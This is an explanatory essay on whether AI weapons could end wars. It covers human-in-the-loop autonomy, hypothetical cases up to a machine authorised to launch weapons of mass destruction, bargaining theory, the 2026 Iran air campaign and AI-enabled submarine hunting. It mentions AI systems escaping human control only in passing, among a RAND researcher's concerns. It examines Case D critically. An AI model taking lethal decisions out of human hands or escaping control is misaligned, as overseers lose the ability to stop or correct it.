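# Using an AI system as a weapon to end a war, and letting a machine make that decision

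## What it means to use an AI system to end a war

A state can try to end a war by force, by destroying the enemy's army or doing enough damage that the enemy's government stops fighting. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software for tasks such as recognising objects in images or planning a series of actions, has changed the tools for doing this. By late 2026 the United States military was using AI software to find and rank targets, and both Russia and Ukraine had flown drones that chose what to hit without a pilot. These developments raise the possibility that a state could use an AI weapon to end a whole war, and could let the machine decide whether to use it.

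Arguments about using an AI system to end a war often conflate three questions, though answering yes to one leaves the other two open. The first is whether a state should use force to end the war at all, rather than negotiate, hold a defensive line or give up. The second is whether, if the state does use force, the weapon should be an AI system. The third is whether a machine, rather than a person, should decide whether, when or whom to strike.

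### Force, means and decision

A government fighting off an invasion may be right to counter-attack and to use AI to find the invader's artillery, while still requiring an officer to approve every strike. It would then be accepting force and the use of AI, but not letting the machine decide. The same government might judge its AI software too poorly tested and send ordinary aircraft instead. That would change its choice of means, but not whether force was justified.

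The invader should not be attacking at all. But if it is going to bomb a railway junction anyway, a guidance system that hits the junction and misses the flats beside it is the better weapon. So even deciding that the use of force is wrong does not settle which weapon should be used.

A machine can also make the decision in a war fought without AI weapons. For example, a general staff might give planning software the authority to order an offensive, which soldiers then carry out with rifles and howitzers. The software might instead calculate that a ceasefire would lead to fewer deaths, and order no attack. Somebody could therefore favour giving a machine the decision and still oppose the use of force in the war at hand.

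Some of these combinations are unlikely in practice, but they matter because people use reasons for one answer to support another. Ending a war sooner is a reason to use force. Software's ability to recognise tanks more reliably than a tired pilot is a reason to use AI as the means. Neither is by itself a reason to remove the officer who confirms the strike, and someone can object to removing the officer without objecting to the software.

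Philosophers and lawyers have long separated the right to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from right conduct in war (*jus in bello*). This division is part of just war theory, the main Western tradition of thought about the ethics of war. The right to go to war depends on factors such as whether the cause is just and whether peaceful means have run out. Right conduct concerns how soldiers fight. On the traditional view it is independent of the cause, so soldiers defending their country can commit crimes and an aggressor's soldiers can fight by the rules. Two rules of conduct, which are also rules of international humanitarian law, come up constantly in debates about AI weapons. *Distinction* requires a force to direct its attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military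 advantage. Both rules already apply to autonomous weapons, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains, but they are hard to apply when the person who activates a weapon does not know exactly what it will hit.

The question of force belongs mainly to the first branch of the theory, and the question of means to the second. The question of the decision doesn't fit neatly into either, because the tradition developed on the assumption that a person decides. The word "proportionality" is also easy to misread. In the law on conduct, it applies to a particular attack and does not permit a commander to add up all the deaths in a war and choose whatever lowers the total.

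### Autonomy, delegation and the loop

In this debate, a machine makes a decision when its output takes effect without a human confirming it. The software does not weigh reasons or answer for the result as a general does. *Delegation* means giving a machine this authority, which can be very narrow. On July 6, 2026, Russian operators sent a drone towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and left the exact aim point to onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times investigation. The finding rests on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Outlook India notes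 that Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, uses nearly the same wording. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* observes that the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably fits the definition.

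A weapon can be autonomous without modern AI. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations gives the example of an anti-personnel mine, which is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. The American directive does not cover mines. In the same article, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says that AI adds the ability to select a target nobody had chosen in advance and to adapt to the surroundings.

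A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions while a human gives the order. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir developed for the US military. According to NDTV, Maven's machine-learning models search incoming data for objects and attach a confidence score to each potential target. Once someone confirms a target, the system recommends ways to strike it, suggests weapons and ranks the options. A human then orders the strike or asks a superior for approval.

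Officers and engineers describe the person's place in this process in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

- With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. Ukraine's defence ministry announced interceptor drones in June 2026 that can guide themselves into an incoming Russian drone, but only after an operator has selected the target and given the command to engage.
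- With a *human on the loop*, the system attacks without waiting for approval and a person can only watch and intervene. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way: the drone can carry out the whole mission, and an operator supervises.
- With a *human out of the loop*, nobody approves the attack and nobody is in a position to stop it. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone of this kind, the V2U, which Russia has used since February 2025. It works where jamming blocks radio control, and can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved.

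These are working labels, and Outlook India cautions that they are not agreed legal classes. Usage varies even within the US government. The Congressional Research Service treats "human out of the loop" as another name for full autonomy, while the Department of Defense also counts on-the-loop weapons as autonomous because they too can attack without further human input.

An observer cannot always tell from the hardware how much control a human has over a weapon. Anduril sold its Altius drone as "on the loop," but users reportedly ran it with a human in the loop. The company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius identifies a potential target, the operator still makes the final call. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. This makes outside checks difficult, because a change of orders or settings could make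 a supervised drone unsupervised without changing how it looks from the ground.

### Four reference cases

In the four cases below, people leave progressively larger choices to the machine. Each description specifies what the system does, so that an argument about one system is not mistakenly applied to another.

| Case | What people decide | What the AI system does |
|---|---|---|
| A: air campaign | They approve each target | Proposes targets |
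| B: drone swarm | They release the swarm against an army | Selects and attacks soldiers and vehicles; nobody can recall it |
| C: cyber attack | They order the attack | Runs the attack that disables a country's power and command networks |
| D: weapons of mass destruction | They grant the authority in advance | Launches if it calculates that this ends the war with fewer deaths |

Case A resembles ordinary practice in at least two armed forces. The United States used Maven in its 2026 air campaign against Iran. In Gaza, Israel has used a system called Habsora to identify buildings and another called Lavender to identify people. NDTV cites a Guardian report that Lavender marked 37,000 potential targets. The Israeli military says that human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

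That approval may not always amount to a decision. Israeli analysts once produced about 50 targets a year and, with the new systems, reportedly reached as many as 100 a day, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. An officer decides on a proposed target by examining the evidence behind it, so one who passes a list along because there is no time to read it has come close to delegating the decision, whatever the written procedure. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes that the software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

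American planners also foresee a looser form of Case A. Bloomberg journalists reviewed a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, so the reply is compatible with the doctrine's passage about future systems.

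Case B has real parallels, all of them much smaller. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about half a dozen, none of which gave off radio signals. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Ukrainian experts found no remote-control antennas on other Russian drones they examined, and took this as one sign that those drones had operated autonomously. Presumably nobody can call back a drone built that way. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that Kyiv had more recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The individual elements of Case B therefore exist, including onboard target selection, attacks on soldiers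 and flight without a radio link, but nobody has yet shown a swarm large enough to defeat an army. David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, told NDTV in October 2026 that "we're not yet at truly autonomous warfare", though he expected more systems that need no pilot within about a year.

Armed forces are organising to use larger numbers of unmanned systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports, from a memorandum Vincent obtained, that the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. Despite its name, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities", which can include drones that a human pilots by radio.

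Case B differs from the Zaporizhzhia attack in two ways besides scale. The first is the target. Under the American directive, a weapon remains *semi-autonomous* if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not if the operator has selected only a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security applies this rule to a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers a search for each of them. An entire army is a much less specific target than that formation, and its members move, surrender and mix with civilians.

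The swarm's other feature is that nobody can recall it. The Department of Defense requires its AI capabilities to be "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. A swarm that nobody can recall would be hard to reconcile with the first requirement, even if built-in limits on time and area met the second. The rules may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Abroad, governments have argued for over a decade, mostly in Geneva, about whether to require "meaningful human control" by treaty.

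Case C remains hypothetical as a whole, although AI already helps people carry out cyber attacks. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that American models such as ChatGPT have greatly strengthened Iranian cyber operations. Running an operation that cuts off a country's power and its commanders' contact with their troops would go far beyond helping human hackers, and no state is known to have ended a war that way. Case C also falls outside the American directive, which expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Even without missiles, Case C raises serious questions of distinction and proportionality, because the same power grid can supply an army headquarters and a hospital.

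In Case D, the machine is given the largest decision, which is whether and when to use weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological). This case is hypothetical, and no government has announced such a system, but researchers are studying related possibilities. In *Computer Says, “War”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) identify two ways existing AI could enter a state's decision to resort to force, automated self-defence and decision support, and they describe a link between AI and nuclear weapons as an emerging reality. Either use could fall well short of Case D. A warning system that advises a president is decision support, and an automated defence reacts to an attack that its sensors have registered.

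On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more. He could test the alarm against what he knew of American strategy, and radar could later confirm or refute it. Unlike that warning system, Case D would have no one in Petrov's position, and it would replace the alarm with a forecast comparing the deaths that would follow a launch with the deaths that would follow if the war went on. After a launch, the forecast could not be fully checked, because no one could observe how many people the continuing war would have killed.

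## How force brings a war to an end

An army can end a war by taking what it was fighting for, or by hurting the enemy until the enemy gives it up. The American economist Thomas Schelling built much of *Arms and Influence* (1966) on this difference. Soldiers who storm a disputed province and drive out its garrison are using brute force, which works whether or not the garrison agrees. Pilots who bomb the enemy's capital until its government withdraws the garrison are practising *compellence*, the use of threats or harm to make an opponent do something. Schelling coined the word to contrast with deterrence, which aims only to keep an opponent from acting.

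Compellence takes strength, as brute force does, but it also depends on the people under attack deciding to comply. They have to know what the attacker wants and believe that the harm will stop if they do it and continue if they don't. A government that expects the bombing to go on whatever it does has no reason to give in. Partly for this reason, Schelling thought the ability to hurt is most useful while the attacker still holds some of it back.

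Most wars end in some kind of settlement, because brute force alone rarely ends one. To leave the loser no choice, the winner would have to destroy or capture nearly every unit that can still fight, occupy the country and hold it against whoever resists. That is expensive, and the losing government usually asks for terms long before that point. A beaten army usually stops fighting because someone it obeys orders it to. Even in May 1945, after Allied armies had overrun most of Germany, the surrender depended on German commanders to sign it and order their remaining units to stop.

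This limits what the weapons in the four reference cases could achieve. The drone swarm in Case B comes closest to brute force, because it could destroy the army holding the ground. But drones can't govern territory, so the swarm's owner would still need troops to occupy it or a government willing to cede it. The air campaign in Case A and the cyber attack in Case C work by compellence unless an invasion follows. If the attack in Case C cuts a government off from its commanders, the government also can't order them to cease fire. In Case D, calculating that a launch would end the war largely means predicting what the enemy's surviving leaders would choose to do.

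### The bargaining model of war

Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree on it without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He, Robert Powell, Dan Reiter and others developed the *bargaining model of war* to explain why governments fight anyway, and why they keep fighting once they have started.

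Suppose states A and B are fighting over territory worth 1. If they fight to the end, A wins all of it with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. The rest of the war also causes losses of a for A and b for B, in the same units. A therefore expects p − a from fighting on, and B expects 1 − p − b.

Suppose a settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A does better by accepting if x is more than p − a. B does better by accepting if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − a and p + b, the *bargaining range*, to more fighting. The width of this range is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so as long as war causes losses, there are settlements that both sides prefer to it.

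The table shows how the range changes when A acquires an AI weapon. In the first row, the odds are even and each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

| Situation | Least A accepts (p − a) | Most B concedes (p + b) | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, p = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| AI weapon raises p to 0.8, and B knows it | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Same weapon, but B still believes p is 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
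| As above, and A's own costs fall to 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.6 | No |
| B still believes p is 0.5, A's costs are 0.1 and B's costs rise to 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes |

When both sides know about the weapon, they can still make peace, but B concedes more because fighting on would leave it worse off. In the third row the weapon is just as good, but B's government doesn't believe in it. B will give up at most 0.6 and A will take no less than 0.7, so the war goes on. Partly persuading B is enough to stop the fighting. Once B puts A's chances at 0.6 instead of 0.5, it will concede 0.7, which A can accept.

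If A tells B about the weapon, B's government has reason to doubt the claim, because it knows A would gain from exaggerating the weapon's strength even if the weapon didn't work. Lindsay (2024) applies the bargaining model to military AI in *The More Dismal Science* and points out that many planned uses of AI depend on surprise. A state that reveals such a capability to make a threat gives the enemy a chance to prepare countermeasures. In the cyber attack in Case C, A could prove that it can get into B's power grid, but B's engineers could then look for the way in and close it. If A keeps quiet, B's government has no reason to change its estimate.

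In Fearon's basic model, the decision to fight replaces bargaining, but Reiter and others treat the war itself as part of the bargaining. Each battle gives both governments evidence about p, the probability that one side will win, and this evidence is harder to fake than a threat. When their estimates of p are close enough, they can settle. An AI weapon could help to end a war by winning battles that the enemy had expected to win.

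### When one side keeps getting stronger

Accurate information isn't enough if A's advantage is still growing. Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of winning this year, a new weapon will raise that to 0.8 next year, and both governments know this. The territory yields an income of 1 a year for ten years, and a war costs each side a tenth of whatever income is at stake.

If B fights now, it expects half of the ten years' income minus its costs, or 5 − 1 = 4. If it settles now, the terms will last only a year. After that, A can threaten a war it would probably win, and any settlement in the new bargaining range will give B between 0.1 and 0.3 a year. Even if A gave B all of the first year's income and then the best terms in the new range, B would end up with only 1 + (9 × 0.3) = 3.7. So B fights now, even though an equal split lasting all ten years would have given each side 5.

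A could promise not to use its later strength to reopen the deal. But no court would enforce the promise, so B has no good reason to believe it. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one cannot trust the other to keep it later. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause war in this way even when neither side is mistaken about the other's strength.

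The example depends on the size and speed of the shift. If the income lasted only two years, A could buy B off by giving it most of the first year's share. A small improvement in drone software would likewise give B little reason to keep fighting. The problem becomes serious when one side expects repeated, large improvements, as many advocates of military AI predict. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same reasoning to a possible conflict between people and AI, and proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities as one remedy. Two warring states could in principle agree to such a cap, but inspectors would struggle to verify limits on software.

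A government that is winning may also refuse generous terms, because it fears that the loser will rearm and fight again. In *How Wars End* (2009), Reiter argued that distrust of any settlement can make a state fight on for total victory, even if that means heavy losses. One of his examples is Britain, which was losing in 1940 but refused to seek terms from Hitler, partly because it didn't expect Germany to honor a peace agreement.

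### Whether bombing makes governments yield

In the model, bombing can bring a settlement closer in two ways. It can raise b, the enemy's losses from the war, for example by destroying cities. Or it can raise p, the attacker's chance of winning, by destroying what the enemy needs in order to fight. The political scientist Robert Pape calls these strategies *punishment* and *denial*. He compared them in *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of 33 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. For each campaign, he asked whether the target made concessions and what the bombing had put at risk. He then used the record of what the target's leaders believed and when they changed course to examine five wars closely: those against Germany, Japan, North Korea and China, North Vietnam, and Iraq.

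Pape found that conventional bombing of civilians hardly ever made a government give in, and that denial worked better when it defeated the enemy's strategy. He compared two American bombing campaigns against North Vietnam, so the attacker and the target were the same in both. From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed the North to make it stop supporting the war in the South, but failed. The North's forces fought mostly as guerrillas and needed so few supplies that bombing roads and depots could not stop them. In 1972 the North invaded the South with tanks and artillery, which needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition. American bombing helped stop that offensive, and the North signed a peace agreement in January 1973.

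The agreement got American forces out of the war but left North Vietnamese troops in the South, which North Vietnam conquered in 1975. Pape also argued that Japan surrendered in 1945 mainly because the naval blockade and the Soviet attack had ruined its plan for defending the home islands. Other historians dispute this, pointing to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the pattern on attempts to coerce with air power from 1917 to 1999. They used a probit regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of success while holding the others constant. Coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's military was more vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no detectable difference.

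Both studies rest on a few dozen campaigns, and states do not choose their targets at random. A government that would yield to a threat often does so before any bombs fall, so its case never enters the data, and this makes bombing look less effective than the threat of it may be. Researchers also have to judge how vulnerable an army was, sometimes when they already know how the war turned out. Some cases are hard to classify, such as NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999. Serbia withdrew its forces after 78 days of bombing and without a ground invasion, but analysts still disagree about how much the bombing, the prospect of an invasion and the loss of Russian support each contributed.

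The findings are still the best guide to what AI targeting might add. Software that finds supply columns and mobile launchers helps with denial, which has a better record than punishment. Using it to hit more power stations or apartment blocks would make punishment more efficient, but there is little evidence that inefficiency is why punishment fails. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* notes that neither Germany's bombing of Britain nor the Allies' far larger bombing of Germany and Japan quickly terrorised the population into submission, as air-power theorists between the world wars had expected bombing to do.

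### The 2026 air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. The American operation, Epic Fury, is the largest real example so far of an air campaign like Case A. The Department of War Inspector General's report to Congress, *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), lists the aims that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated, which were to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and to ensure that Iran never has nuclear weapons. The full mission statement is classified.

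American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who called the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of officials. The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) reports more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, more than 1,500 air defence targets and 450 missile stores. About 4,000 were "dynamic" targets, which appeared only after the aircraft had taken off.

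The bombing paused on April 7, when the two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records that Iran had just rejected a 15-point American peace plan and sent back ten points of its own through Pakistan. On the day of the ceasefire, President Donald Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran missed his deadline. Iran agreed to negotiate and, for two weeks, to let ships pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. This was compellence, and it got a temporary and partial result. Hegseth said the next morning that the military had achieved every objective.

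It had not ended the war. Talks in Islamabad broke down on April 12 over the strait and Iran's uranium stockpile, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (Goel, 2026) covers the rest of the year month by month. Trump told Congress on May 1 that hostilities had "terminated", but American forces struck Iran again on June 9 after accusing it of shooting down a helicopter.

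On June 17 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely. Neither side had been able to dictate these terms. Nine days later American forces struck Iranian missile, drone and radar sites (Sampson, *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites*, 2026). In July, after attacks on ships in the strait, Trump said he believed the ceasefire was over and restored the blockade. The memorandum expired without a permanent deal.

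On November 9 Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over" but kept the blockade in place. Boston 25 News' *Trump after meeting with Qatari PM says he believes war with Iran* (2026) reports that Iran was still asking for an end to the blockade, sanctions relief, the release of its frozen assets, compensation for war damage and a halt to fighting across the region. By December 1 the war was in its tenth month, though the heavy bombing had lasted only 38 days, and Trump was no longer looking for an agreement. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that Iran's parliamentary speaker refused to reopen the strait until the blockade ended.

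Official accounts differ on when the fighting stopped. The Pentagon says that Operation Epic Fury ended on May 5, according to *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict* (LaPorta, 2026). The Inspector General's report on the operation covers events up to June 30, the end of the quarter, and records that hostilities were continuing then. It counts naval action in the strait after the ceasefire as part of the operation.

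The campaign did enormous damage but produced no lasting settlement, possibly because it destroyed too little of what Iran's strategy depended on. After the ceasefire, an Israeli research institute estimated that Iran still had about 2,500 missiles, according to JNS's *US commander* (2026). Danny Citrinowicz, a researcher at the institute, judged that the campaign had not fundamentally changed Tehran's negotiating positions. Iran's best means of pressure was its hold on the strait, and a country doesn't need a navy or a large arsenal to frighten tankers away. In this respect, Iran resembled the guerrillas whom American bombing failed to stop before 1968.

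The commitment problem is another possible explanation. Iran's government had reason to doubt that concessions would make it safe, since the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and then attacked again eight months later. American officials wanted a guarantee that Iran would never have a nuclear weapon, and it is hard for any government to make a promise about the distant future credible. Outsiders cannot prove either explanation, and both may be right.

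### What AI contributed in Iran

The evidence that AI made the campaign faster is fairly good, though almost all of it comes from the people who ran it. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told Manson that AI first screened incoming data so that human analysts could focus on higher-level analysis and verification. People familiar with the operations said these tools included the Maven Smart System, the targeting software described earlier, which could draw on more than 150 data sources. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites Cooper's statement that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. It also cites an Air Force general who said that intelligence now reached the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

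It is much harder to say how many of the 13,000 targets American forces would have missed without AI. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, and it explicitly presents Maven's central role as an assumption. The United States had also spent months moving hundreds of advanced fighter jets and thousands of troops into place, and a force of that size would have hit a great many targets with older methods. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of the software from that of the aircraft. The opening day's tally also includes failures, such as the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

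There is even less reason to credit AI with the April ceasefire. By then Iran had lost its leader and much of its conventional military, Trump was threatening far worse, and Pakistan was carrying proposals between the two sides. Faster targeting may have brought the war to that point days or weeks sooner. It did not settle the dispute over the strait or the uranium, and Maven is not reported to work out what terms an enemy would accept.

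Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a similar criticism when he spoke to O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). He thinks militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", so finding targets faster would have been of little further use.

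### Faster fights and longer wars

*With AI, We'll See Faster Fights, but Longer Wars* (2019) contained a similar prediction seven years earlier. Its author, Margarita Konaev, then a research fellow at Georgetown University, was writing mainly about fighting in cities. She expected AI to speed up individual battles, because software could process drone footage quickly and give commanders a shared picture of the streets as they changed. But she also expected robotic scouts, self-driving supply trucks and better protection to keep more soldiers alive. Casualties are one of the main reasons the public turns against a war, so if they fall, leaders have less reason to stop before they get everything they want. She pointed to American drone strikes against terrorist groups, which had by then gone on for nearly two decades with broad public support.

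The bargaining model also implies that a weapon that spares its owner's soldiers can prolong a war by making the owner more demanding, even if it also makes victory more likely. In the table's fourth row, A's own costs fall from 0.1 to 0.02, and the least it will accept rises from 0.7 to 0.78. B's government would then have to put A's chances of winning at 0.68 before it would agree, up from 0.6.

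Lindsay adds that sparing soldiers can weaken a threat. A state that sends troops shows that it is willing to lose soldiers for what it wants. If it sends only machines, the enemy can't tell whether it is just as determined or is unwilling to lose anyone. An enemy that suspects it is unwilling has a reason to hold out, or to attack civilians to test its resolve. Lindsay cites research on Pakistan by Erik Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh, which found that militants under drone attack tended to carry out more attacks on civilians.

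There is also a serious argument that faster targeting could shorten a war. A mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for only a few minutes, so an air force that needs an hour to find and approve it will usually miss. An air force that needs only a minute can destroy launchers faster than the enemy can move or replace them. This is denial, the kind of bombing with the better record, and speed could make it work against forces that earlier air campaigns could not catch. Heavy early losses would also show the enemy's government that it had misjudged the odds. Ending the war weeks earlier with the same result would save lives on both sides.

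Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, goes further and says that a system which cuts the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. His company sells such a system. Iran's government lost that contest of speed badly but kept fighting. The war in Iran is still consistent with the more careful argument, because the bombing led to a ceasefire within six weeks and a slower campaign might have taken longer. But it is evidence against assuming that a quick ceasefire leads to a quick peace.

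The war fits the title of Konaev's paper better than it fits her explanation. American losses were low for a campaign of this size, with seven killed in action and seven dead from other causes by June 30, and AI may have kept American crews safer. The public still turned against the war, largely because the closure of the strait raised fuel prices. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress on November 3, and he and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had contributed. AI also did not make the war cheap. The Inspector General's report put the military cost at $33.4 billion by the end of June, including $22.3 billion for munitions.

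The belief that a new weapon will bring a quick victory can also start wars. The Brookings commentary gives as examples Germany's 1914 plan to defeat France rapidly, which relied on its excellent railways, and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. It acknowledges that rapid victories sometimes happen. But a government that expects one may choose to fight when it would otherwise have negotiated, so even a weapon that shortens wars might not reduce the number of people killed.

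Once both sides have the technology, neither may gain much from its speed. Lindsay observes that Russia and Ukraine both use drones in a war of attrition, in which each tries to outlast the other, and that better information has increased the need for large numbers of weapons there. An AI weapon could end such a war by itself only if one side had a lead that the other could not copy or counter in time.

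## Whether AI could give one side a decisive weapon

Long before AI, inventors predicted that new weapons would end war. Richard Gatling patented his hand-cranked machine gun in 1862, during the American Civil War. He later wrote that if one man with such a gun could do the fighting of a hundred, countries could have smaller armies, and fewer men would die of wounds and disease. Armies bought machine guns but kept growing. By 1914 every major power in Europe had them, and soldiers dug trenches to survive the fire, which led to a four-year stalemate between armies of millions.

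Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, hoped that weapons would become too terrible to use. In 1892 he told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, because civilised nations would disband their troops once two army corps could destroy each other in a second. The explosives of his time were far less powerful than that, and they filled the artillery shells that did most of the killing in the First World War.

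The atomic bomb came closer to both hopes. Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians still argue over how much the bombs contributed. The United States was the only country with the bomb for the next four years, but it did not force its will on the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948. One reason was that the American arsenal held only about a dozen bombs in 1947. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in a March 2026 interview with the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours that American leaders also thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and that they did not want to be the aggressor in a new war.

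After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, something like Nobel's prediction partly came true. The nuclear-armed great powers have avoided all-out war with each other. But they have still fought smaller wars, and the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan both lost to enemies without nuclear weapons.

### The claim about advanced AI

Gatling's gun and the atomic bomb gave their first owners a lead, but rivals could copy both weapons. Some strategists now argue that AI could produce a lead that is too large or grows too fast for rivals to catch up, because it would speed up the invention of every other weapon. The claim usually concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

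In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly give one state a "wonder weapon". Mitre works at the research organisation RAND but was giving his own views. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of human ones. A state with that model might disable an enemy's networks so thoroughly that the enemy could not strike back through them. This is the first of his five problems. The others are a slower shift in the balance of power, weapons knowledge in the hands of amateurs, AI systems that escape human control, and instability while states race for the technology. On the second problem, he adds that in military history the states that adopted a technology well have tended to do better than the state that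 got it first, which is a reason not to expect too much from a brief lead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could defeat its opponents in conventional war, but they could still threaten it with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could remove that threat too, leaving no rival able to resist. Only a strategic monopoly would be a *decisive advantage* over a nuclear power, meaning a military lead large enough to defeat or disarm an opponent before it can respond effectively.

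To gain a strategic monopoly, a state would have to overcome its rival's *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. It could destroy the weapons before the rival can fire them, block the order to fire, or shoot the missiles down in flight.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. AI might be able to combine faint signals from thousands of sonars, magnetic sensors and satellites to track a submarine. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes using satellites to look for a submarine's wake with radar and its hull with lasers. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found.

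The submarine's owner can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that geography also helps. American missile submarines can disappear into tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, while Russian and Chinese ones stay closer to home, where ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. A navy can install and maintain sensors much more easily off its own coast than off an enemy's, so he expects that for at least 20 years the new technology will protect submarines more than it threatens them.

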